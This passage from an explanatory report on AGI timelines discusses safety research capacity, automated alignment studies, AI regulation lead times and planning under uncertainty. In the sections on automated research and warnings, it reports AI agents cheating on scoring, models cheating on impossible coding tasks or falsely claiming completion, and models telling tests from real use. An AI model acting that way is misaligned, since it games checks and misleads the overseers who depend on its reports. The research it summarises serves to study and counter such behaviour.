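| None | 36% (ready end of 2030) | 29% (end of 2028) |
| Half | 43% (end of 2032) | 39% (end of 2031) |
| Three quarters | 46% (end of 2033) | 45% (mid-2033) |
| All | 50% (end of 2034) | 50% (end of 2034) |

Some safety work has to be done in a fixed order. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a common plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers judge whether the next is safe. A company cannot use the second generation to check the third until the second exists, however many people it hires. Other work, such as testing one model for many different faults, is easy to divide among people. Nobody has measured how much safety work is of each kind.

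New staff also take time to become useful. Fellowship programmes were expecting to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than the whole field employed a year earlier, but there are few experienced researchers who could supervise them. Doubling the staff could therefore produce less than twice as much useful work for several years.

### When one date affects the other

These calculations treat the two dates as independent, but the same progress that brings AGI closer could also speed up safety research. Suppose safeguards take until the end of 2034 if AI advances slowly, but better tools bring them forward to the end of 2030 if AI advances fast enough to reach AGI before 2035. AGI then arrives first only if it comes by the end of 2030, a 36% chance. Doubling the staff gives the same improvement when all the work can be done in parallel.

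Fast progress could also draw people away from safety. Suppose a larger workforce would have safeguards ready by the end of 2030. But if AGI looks likely before the end of 2034, companies move the extra staff to building products, and the safeguards slip back to the end of 2034. The chance that AGI arrives first returns to 50%, so the extra hiring doesn't help in the cases where it was needed.

The risk is tied even more closely to the speed of AI development if the essential safety work requires AI that is almost AGI. Suppose that researchers need two years with such systems. The safeguards will be ready in time if the systems appear three years before AGI, but a year late if they appear only one year before, whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2045. The risk then depends on how quickly AI improves just before AGI, and a later AGI date would not reduce it by itself. A strong research feedback loop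 would shorten the time between near-AGI systems and AGI, while a pause that everyone observed could lengthen it.

### Whether safety work can start early

Researchers disagree about how much useful work they can do before those systems exist. The field's history has examples on both sides, and *A genealogy of AI safety* describes two.

In 2017, researchers published a method for training AI on human preferences. People compare pairs of results, and the AI learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method came out of safety research and later became a standard way to train chatbots, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Researchers developed it on far weaker AI than today's, but it still worked on much larger models.

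The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had less success with a more abstract approach. In 2013 it turned to mathematical theories of how an ideal decision-maker would reason, hoping to understand an AI of that kind before anyone built one. AI then advanced through large neural networks, and donors lost interest in theory that did not depend on how those networks work. In 2024 the institute moved from technical research to communications and policy.

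The difference suggests that early safety work stays useful when it concerns the kind of AI that companies go on to build. Whether today's work will stay useful therefore depends partly on whether AGI needs new ideas. If AGI is a larger version of current models, researchers can already practise on similar systems, but if it needs a very different design, they may have to repeat much of their work.

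Early success can also be misleading. Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people intend, and Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on AI that is weaker than people. Current models often reveal their intentions, for example by writing down what they plan to do. The AI Security Institute team warns that methods that work on these models may fail on AI beyond human level. Training on human preferences has this weakness, because an AI that learns to win approval may also learn to make mistakes that its reviewers miss.

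### AI as a safety researcher

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that AI can do safety research itself. The study, partly by Anthropic staff, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and giving harmful answers to cleverly worded requests.

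For each fault, a group of AI agents first surveyed the research literature. Five more agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and shared the result with the others. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. A separate program scored each method on three to five safety tests by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

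share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one test and 4% on another scores 16% overall, compared with an ordinary average of 34%. They disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

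For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a safety test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In most cases, the gains also held up in Petri, an auditing tool that tests whether a model misbehaves in difficult conversations.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who could spend up to eight hours on each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

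The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods. The highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the method is. The difference in price is easier to interpret. At $4 an hour each, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Even a method somewhat worse than a human expert's could be worth having at that price, because a company could run hundreds of such searches.

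A more ambitious trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The winning method needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, the agents were trying to raise that same audit score, and the early version had already received some alignment training, so the result does not show that 60 hours of automated work can replace most of Anthropic's safety training.

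The improvements were also incomplete. In one set of runs on the tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive later training on other tasks. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

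All ten faults already had tests, which made them suitable for automation. Three months earlier, Bowkis and colleagues had worried about safety work that has no clear test and that people often judge badly, such as deciding whether an AI that behaves well in an experiment will also behave well when it has real power. In most sciences, later results expose mistakes of judgement, but people might discover a mistake about the safety of a very capable AI only after a company has released it.

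They expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than a person's. Training rewards an AI for work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers overlook. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Companies can already measure some dishonesty. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time.

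Combining many results can also mislead, even if each is sound on its own terms, because they may all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. If ten independent studies each halve the odds, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI models work, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the studies are worthless, the chance that the AI is pursuing its own goals is about 5%, fifty times as high. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share such assumptions, so a thousand studies run by them could provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

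Researchers have proposed breaking hard judgements into smaller questions that people can check, or having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues think these methods may help but do not yet deal with shared errors. They suggest testing the methods on finished research projects whose answers the AI has not seen.

The two papers are therefore compatible. Automation brings the safeguards forward by an amount that depends on how much of the remaining work has a reliable test. Suppose AI makes the testable part ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If half of the eight years of work is testable, the total falls to 4.4 years and the chance that AGI arrives first falls from 50% to 37%. If only a fifth is testable, the chance falls only to 45%.

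AI that speeds up safety research will probably speed up other AI research too. If half of the safety work is testable but AI also halves the time left until AGI, the chance that AGI arrives first rises from 37% to 52%, slightly higher than with no automation. Chen and colleagues warn that safety could improve more slowly than capability because they expect feedback on capability to be easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training, but some faults may appear only when an AI has worked for days.

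## Why an unknown date makes preparation hard

Besides safety research, people would want many other preparations in place before AGI arrives, such as laws, trained inspectors, better defences against hacking, and support for workers who lose their jobs. Each has a lead time, the time from the decision to start until the preparation works. The argument that an unknown date makes preparation hard has four premises: preparations take years; the plausible dates for AGI span a much longer period; convincing evidence that a danger is near may arrive too late for anyone to start preparing; and being ready too early has drawbacks, as being ready too late does.

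If all four premises are true, no single schedule suits every plausible date. Preparation that takes five years and starts at the end of 2026 will be ready at the end of 2031. That is too late if AGI comes in 2029, and the preparation may be well over a decade out of date if AGI comes in 2045. Each premise is a matter of degree, so the argument is stronger for some preparations than for others.

### How long preparations take

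The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed them, attributes the change to delays in producing the technical standards companies needed to comply and in setting up national supervisory authorities.

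Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) dates the publication of the postponement to 24 July. The postponement took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

New York has moved faster. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. From 1 January 2027, developers of the most advanced models will have to publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026).

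| What happened | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Duties apply, December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in products | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Duties apply, August 2028 | 7 years 4 months |
| EU regulation postponing those duties | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
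| New York's RAISE Act | Legislature's vote, June 2025 | Duties apply, January 2027 | About 18 months |
| OpenAI's cyber designations | First "High" model, February 2026 | First "Critical" model, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The length of a lead time depends on which event counts as the start. California's law on advanced AI took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it but nearly two years after the introduction of a broader bill, which he vetoed in 2024.

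Critics of this premise can point out that governments move much faster when they have to. The EU needed only eight months to postpone its rules, and EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, says lawmakers gave the new dates "utmost priority". The regulation that postponed the rules also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than five months after the regulation's adoption. In 2020 drug companies developed Covid vaccines in under a year, although a new vaccine had usually taken about ten years.

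But emergency measures rely on what people have already built. The vaccine makers could draw on years of research into related viruses. In March 2020 the United States Congress passed extra unemployment pay within weeks, but it gave everyone the same $600 a week, partly because many states' computers were too old to calculate a share of each person's wages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, makes the same point about mass redundancies caused by AI, because unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs need years of legislation and administration beforehand. (Language models drafted most of that report, and researchers checked and revised it.) The first premise is therefore weak for a simple ban but strong for anything that needs technical standards, trained staff or a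 new institution.

### How far apart the dates are

The middle half of the example timeline runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2045. That is 18 years, more than twice as long as the EU needs to go from a proposal to working rules.

The wide range of possible dates for AGI makes planning hard, because a known date would be easy to plan for, whether it was early or late. A government that knew AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2043 could start a five-year preparation in 2034 and finish on time. If it knew AGI would arrive in 2028, it would drop its longer projects and do whatever it could finish in a year. Preparing for both possibilities means paying for emergency measures that may be unnecessary and long projects that may never be finished.

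The RAND report said in early 2026 that the range of dates had narrowed, and in November Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, governments' main problem is too little time rather than uncertainty. But those forecasters' dates have moved by years within months, so a government that treats 2027 as settled takes a large risk.

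A better reply is that nobody needs the date of AGI. A hospital needs to know when AI will be able to break into its network, whether or not AI can also do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by then. Narrower dangers do have clearer dates, and a planner who separates them has a smaller range of dates to plan for. Those dates are still hard to pin down. In August 2026, OpenAI could not say whether GPT-6 Astra, a model it had already built, had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking.

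### How much warning to expect

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous AI abilities, defines two levels of hacking ability. A "High" model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

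OpenAI first released a model under its "High" rules on 5 February 2026, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Reuters reported that the company said on 7 August it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical". *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it was, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. Outsiders therefore had seven months between the "High" and "Critical" designations, and less than four weeks between the first public warning about Astra and the start of its release. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before either designation, but its duties won't apply until four months after the "Critical" one.

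The seven months are a rough guide to the speed of AI progress. OpenAI applied the "High" rules in February as a precaution, so the model may not have reached that level, in which case the true gap was shorter. Both designations are OpenAI's judgements about its own models, and one interval is weak evidence about the next. OpenAI also had a safeguard it could apply quickly. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

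The warning could be shorter still if tests fail to detect a danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, found that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests and distinguish tests from real use. A dangerous ability might therefore go unnoticed until an attack after release provides the first convincing evidence of it.

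However, the warnings about AI in general have come gradually. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, observes that the real world is extremely far from what speculative writing often described ten or fifteen years ago, when it imagined superintelligence arriving without notice. People once debated whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision. Companies have now done all three, and there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting round safeguards.

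This objection is serious if warning time starts when the evidence first appears, but a warning is useful only once it persuades the people who have to act. AI has passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, yet, as the RAND report notes, no single milestone has dramatically changed policy. Suppose a government needs five years to prepare, and the evidence convinces it to start only two years before the danger arrives. Its preparations will finish three years late, and a later arrival date would not help if the government were still convinced only two years ahead.

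### The costs of being early and late

If AGI arrives before governments are prepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments would have to improvise rules during a crisis. Preparing too early might seem to waste little money, because testing centres and trained staff would be useful even if AGI came much later than expected. Many people conclude that governments should prepare for the earliest plausible date.

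The RAND report gives the case against taking such precautions for everything. Strict rules cost start-ups more, relative to their size, than they cost large companies, and could leave AI in the hands of a few firms. They could also restrict AI that defends computer networks. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted because of a rule. The argument that any extra precaution might prevent a catastrophe could also justify almost unlimited spending.

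Early rules can also be wrong about the technology. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classified systems mainly by their intended use, such as hiring or policing, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT, which has no single intended use, came out the following year, and lawmakers had to write new rules for such models partway through the process. If the EU had finished the act in 2022, it would have had to start amending it almost immediately.

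The difference in cost is therefore a good reason to prepare early if the preparation will be useful whenever AGI arrives, but a much weaker one if preparing early means guessing how AGI will work or restricting things people do now.

### Two dilemmas about acting early

Bengio's team calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm.

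The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was slightly out of date when it appeared. It used evidence published before December 2025, and said AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the report, had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, meaning it could complete tasks that take a person that long about 80% of the time. If "reliably" means an 80% success rate, the figure had more than doubled. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

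In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The commission could do something about the dust, but it could hardly have foreseen suburbs where people need a car.

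The two dilemmas are easy to confuse because both make it risky to act early and risky to wait. In Collingridge's dilemma, waiting is risky because the technology becomes entrenched and people lose the power to change it. In the evidence dilemma, acting early is risky because the policy may become entrenched, and waiting is risky because people can be harmed in the meantime. Collingridge also assumed that the effects of a technology eventually become clear, but if AI keeps changing quickly, the best evidence may always describe systems that companies have already replaced.

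Faster research would therefore ease the evidence dilemma but would not restore control over a technology already in wide use. A model becomes impossible to withdraw on the day a company publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone can copy them. The EU's postponement also reduces control, but more slowly, by giving companies more time to bring exempt systems to market. A company may keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new duties if it put the first unit on the market before they apply and does not significantly change the design.

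### What two years of waiting costs

Suppose a government could start a five-year preparation at the end of 2026, or spend two years gathering evidence first. In the example timeline, there is a 39% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2031 and a 46% chance that it arrives by the end of 2033. Waiting therefore adds about seven percentage points to the chance that AGI arrives before the preparation is finished.

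To be worth that extra risk, the two years have to reveal something valuable. Suppose there is a chance w that the planned design is wrong, and that this will be clear by the end of 2028 whether or not the government has started. If it starts now and the design is wrong, it loses the money it has spent, S, and begins again, finishing at the end of 2033. If the design is right, it finishes two years earlier than it would have by waiting. Waiting pays when:

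w × S > (1 − w) × d × L

d is the extra chance that AGI arrives before the preparation is ready, and L is the average loss if it does. The left side is the waste that waiting avoids, and the right side is the loss from finishing later when the design was already right.

Suppose L is £100 billion, the first two years of work cost £5 billion, and the design is as likely to be wrong as right. Waiting saves £2.5 billion on average but costs £3.6 billion, so the government should start now.

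The answer changes for someone who expects AGI later. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If that probability is spread evenly over the years from the end of 2026, waiting adds only about three percentage points to the risk and costs £1.7 billion, so the government should wait. The table also includes an invented timeline that is much earlier than the one in the example.

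| Timeline | AGI by end of 2031 | AGI by end of 2033 | Average cost of waiting | Average saving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very early: 80% by end of 2028, 90% by end of 2034 | 85% | 88% | £1.7bn | £2.5bn | Wait |
| Example timeline | 39% | 46% | £3.6bn | £2.5bn | Start now |
| Late: 40% by end of 2050 | 8% | 12% | £1.7bn | £2.5bn | Wait |

The very early and the late timelines lead to the same answer because the harm from waiting depends only on the chance that AGI arrives between the two completion dates. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 should not hurry to finish a project in 2031, since it will probably be too late anyway, and would do better to spend the money on something quicker. Expecting AGI soon therefore doesn't make every preparation urgent.

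The choice also depends on how confident the government is in its design. It should wait if the chance that the design is wrong is above 59% on the example timeline, or above 40% on the late timeline.

A government may learn less by waiting than the formula assumes, because many faults become visible only when people try to build something. If it can learn only by starting, it saves nothing by waiting. The EU discovered how long its technical standards would take by trying to produce them, and according to its new regulation, experience with the parts of the AI Act already in force can guide the rest.

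The size of the loss can matter more than any of this. If being unready would cost £10 trillion on average instead of £100 billion, waiting would be the better choice on the example timeline only if the design was more than 99% likely to be wrong. Even on the late timeline, the design would have to be more than 98% likely to be wrong. The decision would then depend much less on when AGI arrives than on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

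### Whether governments should use AI risk probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They reason that a government that restricts what people can do owes them a justification, and that in a liberal democracy this justification should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A probability can justify a restriction only if the forecaster can explain how they arrived at it.

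Forecasters can estimate some risks from similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar enough to human extinction by AI has ever happened. They can estimate others with a reliable model. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of AI development and government policy. That leaves forecasters with their own judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

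A good record on other questions does not settle whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the exact probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she would rate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too likely. Her mistake affects one forecast in a hundred and lowers her score on those by about 0.01 on average under a common logarithmic scoring rule. Her overall average is therefore about 0.0001 worse, while luck moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.3. Showing with confidence that she was the worse forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts.

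They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform or destroy the world are more likely to study it and then spend their time among others who agree. Once there is an estimate, people can use it in a cost-benefit calculation to justify drastic action, since even a 1% risk to billions of lives outweighs almost any cost. The £10 trillion example above works the same way.

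Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. They want governments to act, and favour policies that fit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They also think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful, because forecasters can build a track record on them. When they wrote, the Metaculus forecast gave a 96% chance that AI would match people by 2040. They agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined a match by performance in graduate exams.

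Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against precise extinction estimates, but it does not follow that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. A government that leaves AI alone is also judging the risk, even if it never writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the danger is small. They also claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. That claim is a judgement about the same uncertain future, and they leave its defence to a later essay.

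Cotra replied in May 2026, two years later, and she is more sympathetic to their position than most people who share her worries. She compares science to a court, which ignores rumours about a defendant even when they are true. Similarly strict standards make science slow, but they let people with very different starting views agree on what the evidence has established. She accepts that the arguments about superintelligence are speculative. If governments relaxed their standards for evidence, she would expect vaccine bans and other harmful policies sooner than careful AI regulation.

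But she thinks applying these standards to AI has a serious chance of getting people killed, because the field changes faster than scientists can study it. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and something like a scientific consensus took about eighty years to form. AI researchers may not have even a few years. When METR tried to follow up its trial of early-2025 programming tools with tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants were so reluctant to work without AI that some dropped out and others changed the tasks they worked on.

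Cotra still hopes for scientific agreement, but doubts that the evidence for it will ever be as strong as the evidence linking tobacco to lung cancer. Rapid progress gives researchers more to test and shows sooner whose predictions were right. She thinks a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards could form in time. But the RAND report calls waiting for consensus unworkable, because experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the question.

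The dispute is therefore partly about how long scientists will take to agree. On the example timeline, if a government began a five-year preparation at the end of 2026 without waiting for agreement, there would be a 39% chance that AGI arrived before it finished. Waiting would raise that chance to 46% if scientists agreed by the end of 2028, and to 52% if they took until the end of 2030.

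## Ways to prepare without knowing the date

Governments, companies and charities can prepare for AGI without settling on a date. They can divide their effort between early and late arrival, choose measures that would help whenever it arrives, plan for several possible futures, watch for warning signs, or promise to act when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Each method depends on something that may be missing, such as an accurate test or funding that lasts for decades.

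### Dividing effort between early and late dates

In his essay for Forethought, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts say it might not. Ord fears that many government ministers will treat AI timelines the same way and believe whichever date suits them. He wants planners to take every credible date into account.

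A planner who follows this advice would split the future into periods, estimate the chance that AGI arrives in each, and list the projects that could finish in time. They would then put money and people where they would help most, and repeat the exercise when forecasts change. The method assumes that the work needed depends on when AGI arrives.

The best way to split researchers between periods depends on how quickly the benefit of adding more of them shrinks. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, a reasonable guess is that each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of one more researcher is then proportional to p/x, where p is the chance that AGI arrives in a given period and x is the number of researchers preparing for that period. The best split makes this value equal across periods, so x is proportional to p. On the example timeline, AGI has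 a 36% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 39% chance of arriving from 2031 to 2045, and a 25% chance of arriving later or not at all. A field of 1,000 researchers would therefore assign about 360, 390 and 250 people to the three periods.

One person doesn't need to copy that split. If 600 of the 1,000 were already preparing for early dates, 300 for the middle period and 100 for late dates, a newcomer would add about four times as much by working only on late dates as only on early ones. People's skills also differ. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately should probably focus on early dates. Donors may achieve more by preparing for somewhat later ones, because new organisations need years before they can spend large sums well.

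Slow projects can be worthwhile even for someone who takes early dates seriously. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so for him a book keeps 80% of its value. On the example timeline, a project that takes effect at the end of 2031 keeps 61% of its value, and one that takes effect at the end of 2036 keeps 45%. To match a project that takes effect immediately, they would have to be about 1.6 and 2.2 times as good, respectively.

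Ord thinks many projects pass that test, because a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

#### Whether early dates deserve extra weight

The best-known argument for giving early dates more weight than their probability comes from Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) with work for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that (L, for later):

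value of work on S / value of work on L = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work people will have done by the time AI arrives. If AI comes later, more people will have had more time to work on the problem, so one person's contribution today will make up a smaller share of the total.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these medians implies that work on early dates is about three times as valuable as work on later ones, even though his colleagues thought an early arrival much less likely. The estimates varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the last ratio.

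He also tried a model in which work attracts more work. If the field grows at a steady rate, someone who makes it 1% larger today also makes it 1% larger when AI arrives, so a late date no longer dilutes their contribution. The formula becomes:

value of work on S / value of work on L = (p_S / p_L) × (h_L / h_S)

where h is the work people have done so far. The median for the second ratio was 3, which makes work on late dates about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and leaned slightly towards more work on early dates.

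His numbers are now out of date. On the example timeline, AGI is as likely to arrive by the end of 2034 as after it, so the first ratio is about 1 instead of 0.22. If nothing else had changed, the first model would favour early dates by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. But interest in early dates has grown too. If people have already done three times as much work on early dates as on late ones, the second model favours late dates by 3 to 1.

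Early dates may also deserve less weight in planning because people can do little to change the outcome in a year or two. A later date leaves time to recruit, invest and learn. According to Forethought, the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large by the end of 2034.

Forethought also estimates that preventing an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research is fully automated around 2035 than if it is fully automated by 2027. Progress would probably be slower after a later start, so institutions would have a better chance of dealing with other dangers, such as a small group seizing power. If the two cases are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should favour the 2027 case only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points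 there. Forethought presents this as a rough research note, and the values it assigns to different futures are guesses.

The method's main weakness is that nobody runs the whole field or knows what everyone in it is doing. Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for an early arrival. He suspects that AI risk specialists may focus too much on one, but he cannot be sure without seeing the full range of their work. Without a reliable count of who is preparing for which period, newcomers cannot tell where they are most needed.

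### Choosing measures that help under every date

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises planners to first fund preparations that would be useful whenever AGI arrived. To identify them, planners would ask how useful each proposed measure would be if transformative AI arrived in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different design. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination would be useful in all three cases. Strict safety rules that take effect soon make sense only if transformative AI arrives early, while waiting to see how jobs change makes sense only if it arrives late. Planners who choose either should state their assumption about timing and decide when to revisit it.

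The table shows that a general measure can be the best choice overall without being the best for any single period. The scores are invented and run from 0 (no protection) to 100 (full protection). A plan's largest shortfall is the biggest gap between its score and the best plan's score for the same period.

| Plan | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI in 2031–2045 | AGI later | Average on the example timeline | Largest shortfall |
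|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 60 | 40 | 20 | 42 | 70 |
| Long projects | 0 | 60 | 90 | 46 | 60 |
| General resilience | 40 | 50 | 60 | 49 | 30 |

Someone who is 80% sure that AGI will arrive by 2030, and splits the remaining 20% evenly, should still choose emergency measures, which would average 54, compared with 43 for general resilience. General resilience is mainly for people who don't trust their own probabilities, or who have to agree on a plan with people whose probabilities differ.

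Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and define resilience as the capacity to deal with harm. They sort possible measures into four groups:

- protection for things that help a society absorb any shock, such as a free press and fair labour markets
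- groundwork, such as research on AI risks and more technical expertise in government
- direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that spread AI more widely, such as support for open models and competition between companies

Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three groups of measures would help whatever happens. The last group, which includes open models, would help if AI is a normal technology, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one widely used model can exploit every product built on it. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for a similar reason. But open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor still cautiously recommend these measures, and want governments to be ready to change course.

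Some people who disagree with *AI as Normal Technology* accept its policy advice. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that paper's main argument but says its policy conclusions may be right. The critique argues that AI's unusual power makes it even more important not to slow down work on defences. A measure that appeals to people with such different expectations is more likely to survive a change of government or a surprise in the technology.

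The RAND report also recommends timing each measure according to its purpose. Governments should base security measures on what AI can do before its release, and assume one of the shorter plausible timelines. They should fund research steadily, whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is costly. They can adjust help for workers as they see the effects on jobs, provided the system for delivering that help already exists.

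New York's RAISE Act is an example of this approach, because incident reports and published risk-management documents would be useful in 2028 or 2048. More ambitious measures have struggled to attract money. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by Narayanan and Kapoor at the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, discusses why governments had so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. A likely reason is that politicians win few votes for preventing an attack, since voters never see it happen.

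*Radical Optionality*, which argues for building government capacity that would be useful in a broad range of scenarios, assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and that a technology this powerful will eventually need some government oversight. Trained officials and good tests make that oversight possible, but a government must also decide what to forbid. A country could fund every measure in the first three groups and still have no rule to stop a company from training a dangerous system.

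### Planning with scenarios

Scenario planning helps people prepare for events whose probability they cannot reliably estimate. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell developed the modern method in the 1960s and 1970s, largely through the work of Pierre Wack. Supporters say it helped Shell respond quickly to the 1970s oil crisis because managers had already considered that kind of shock.

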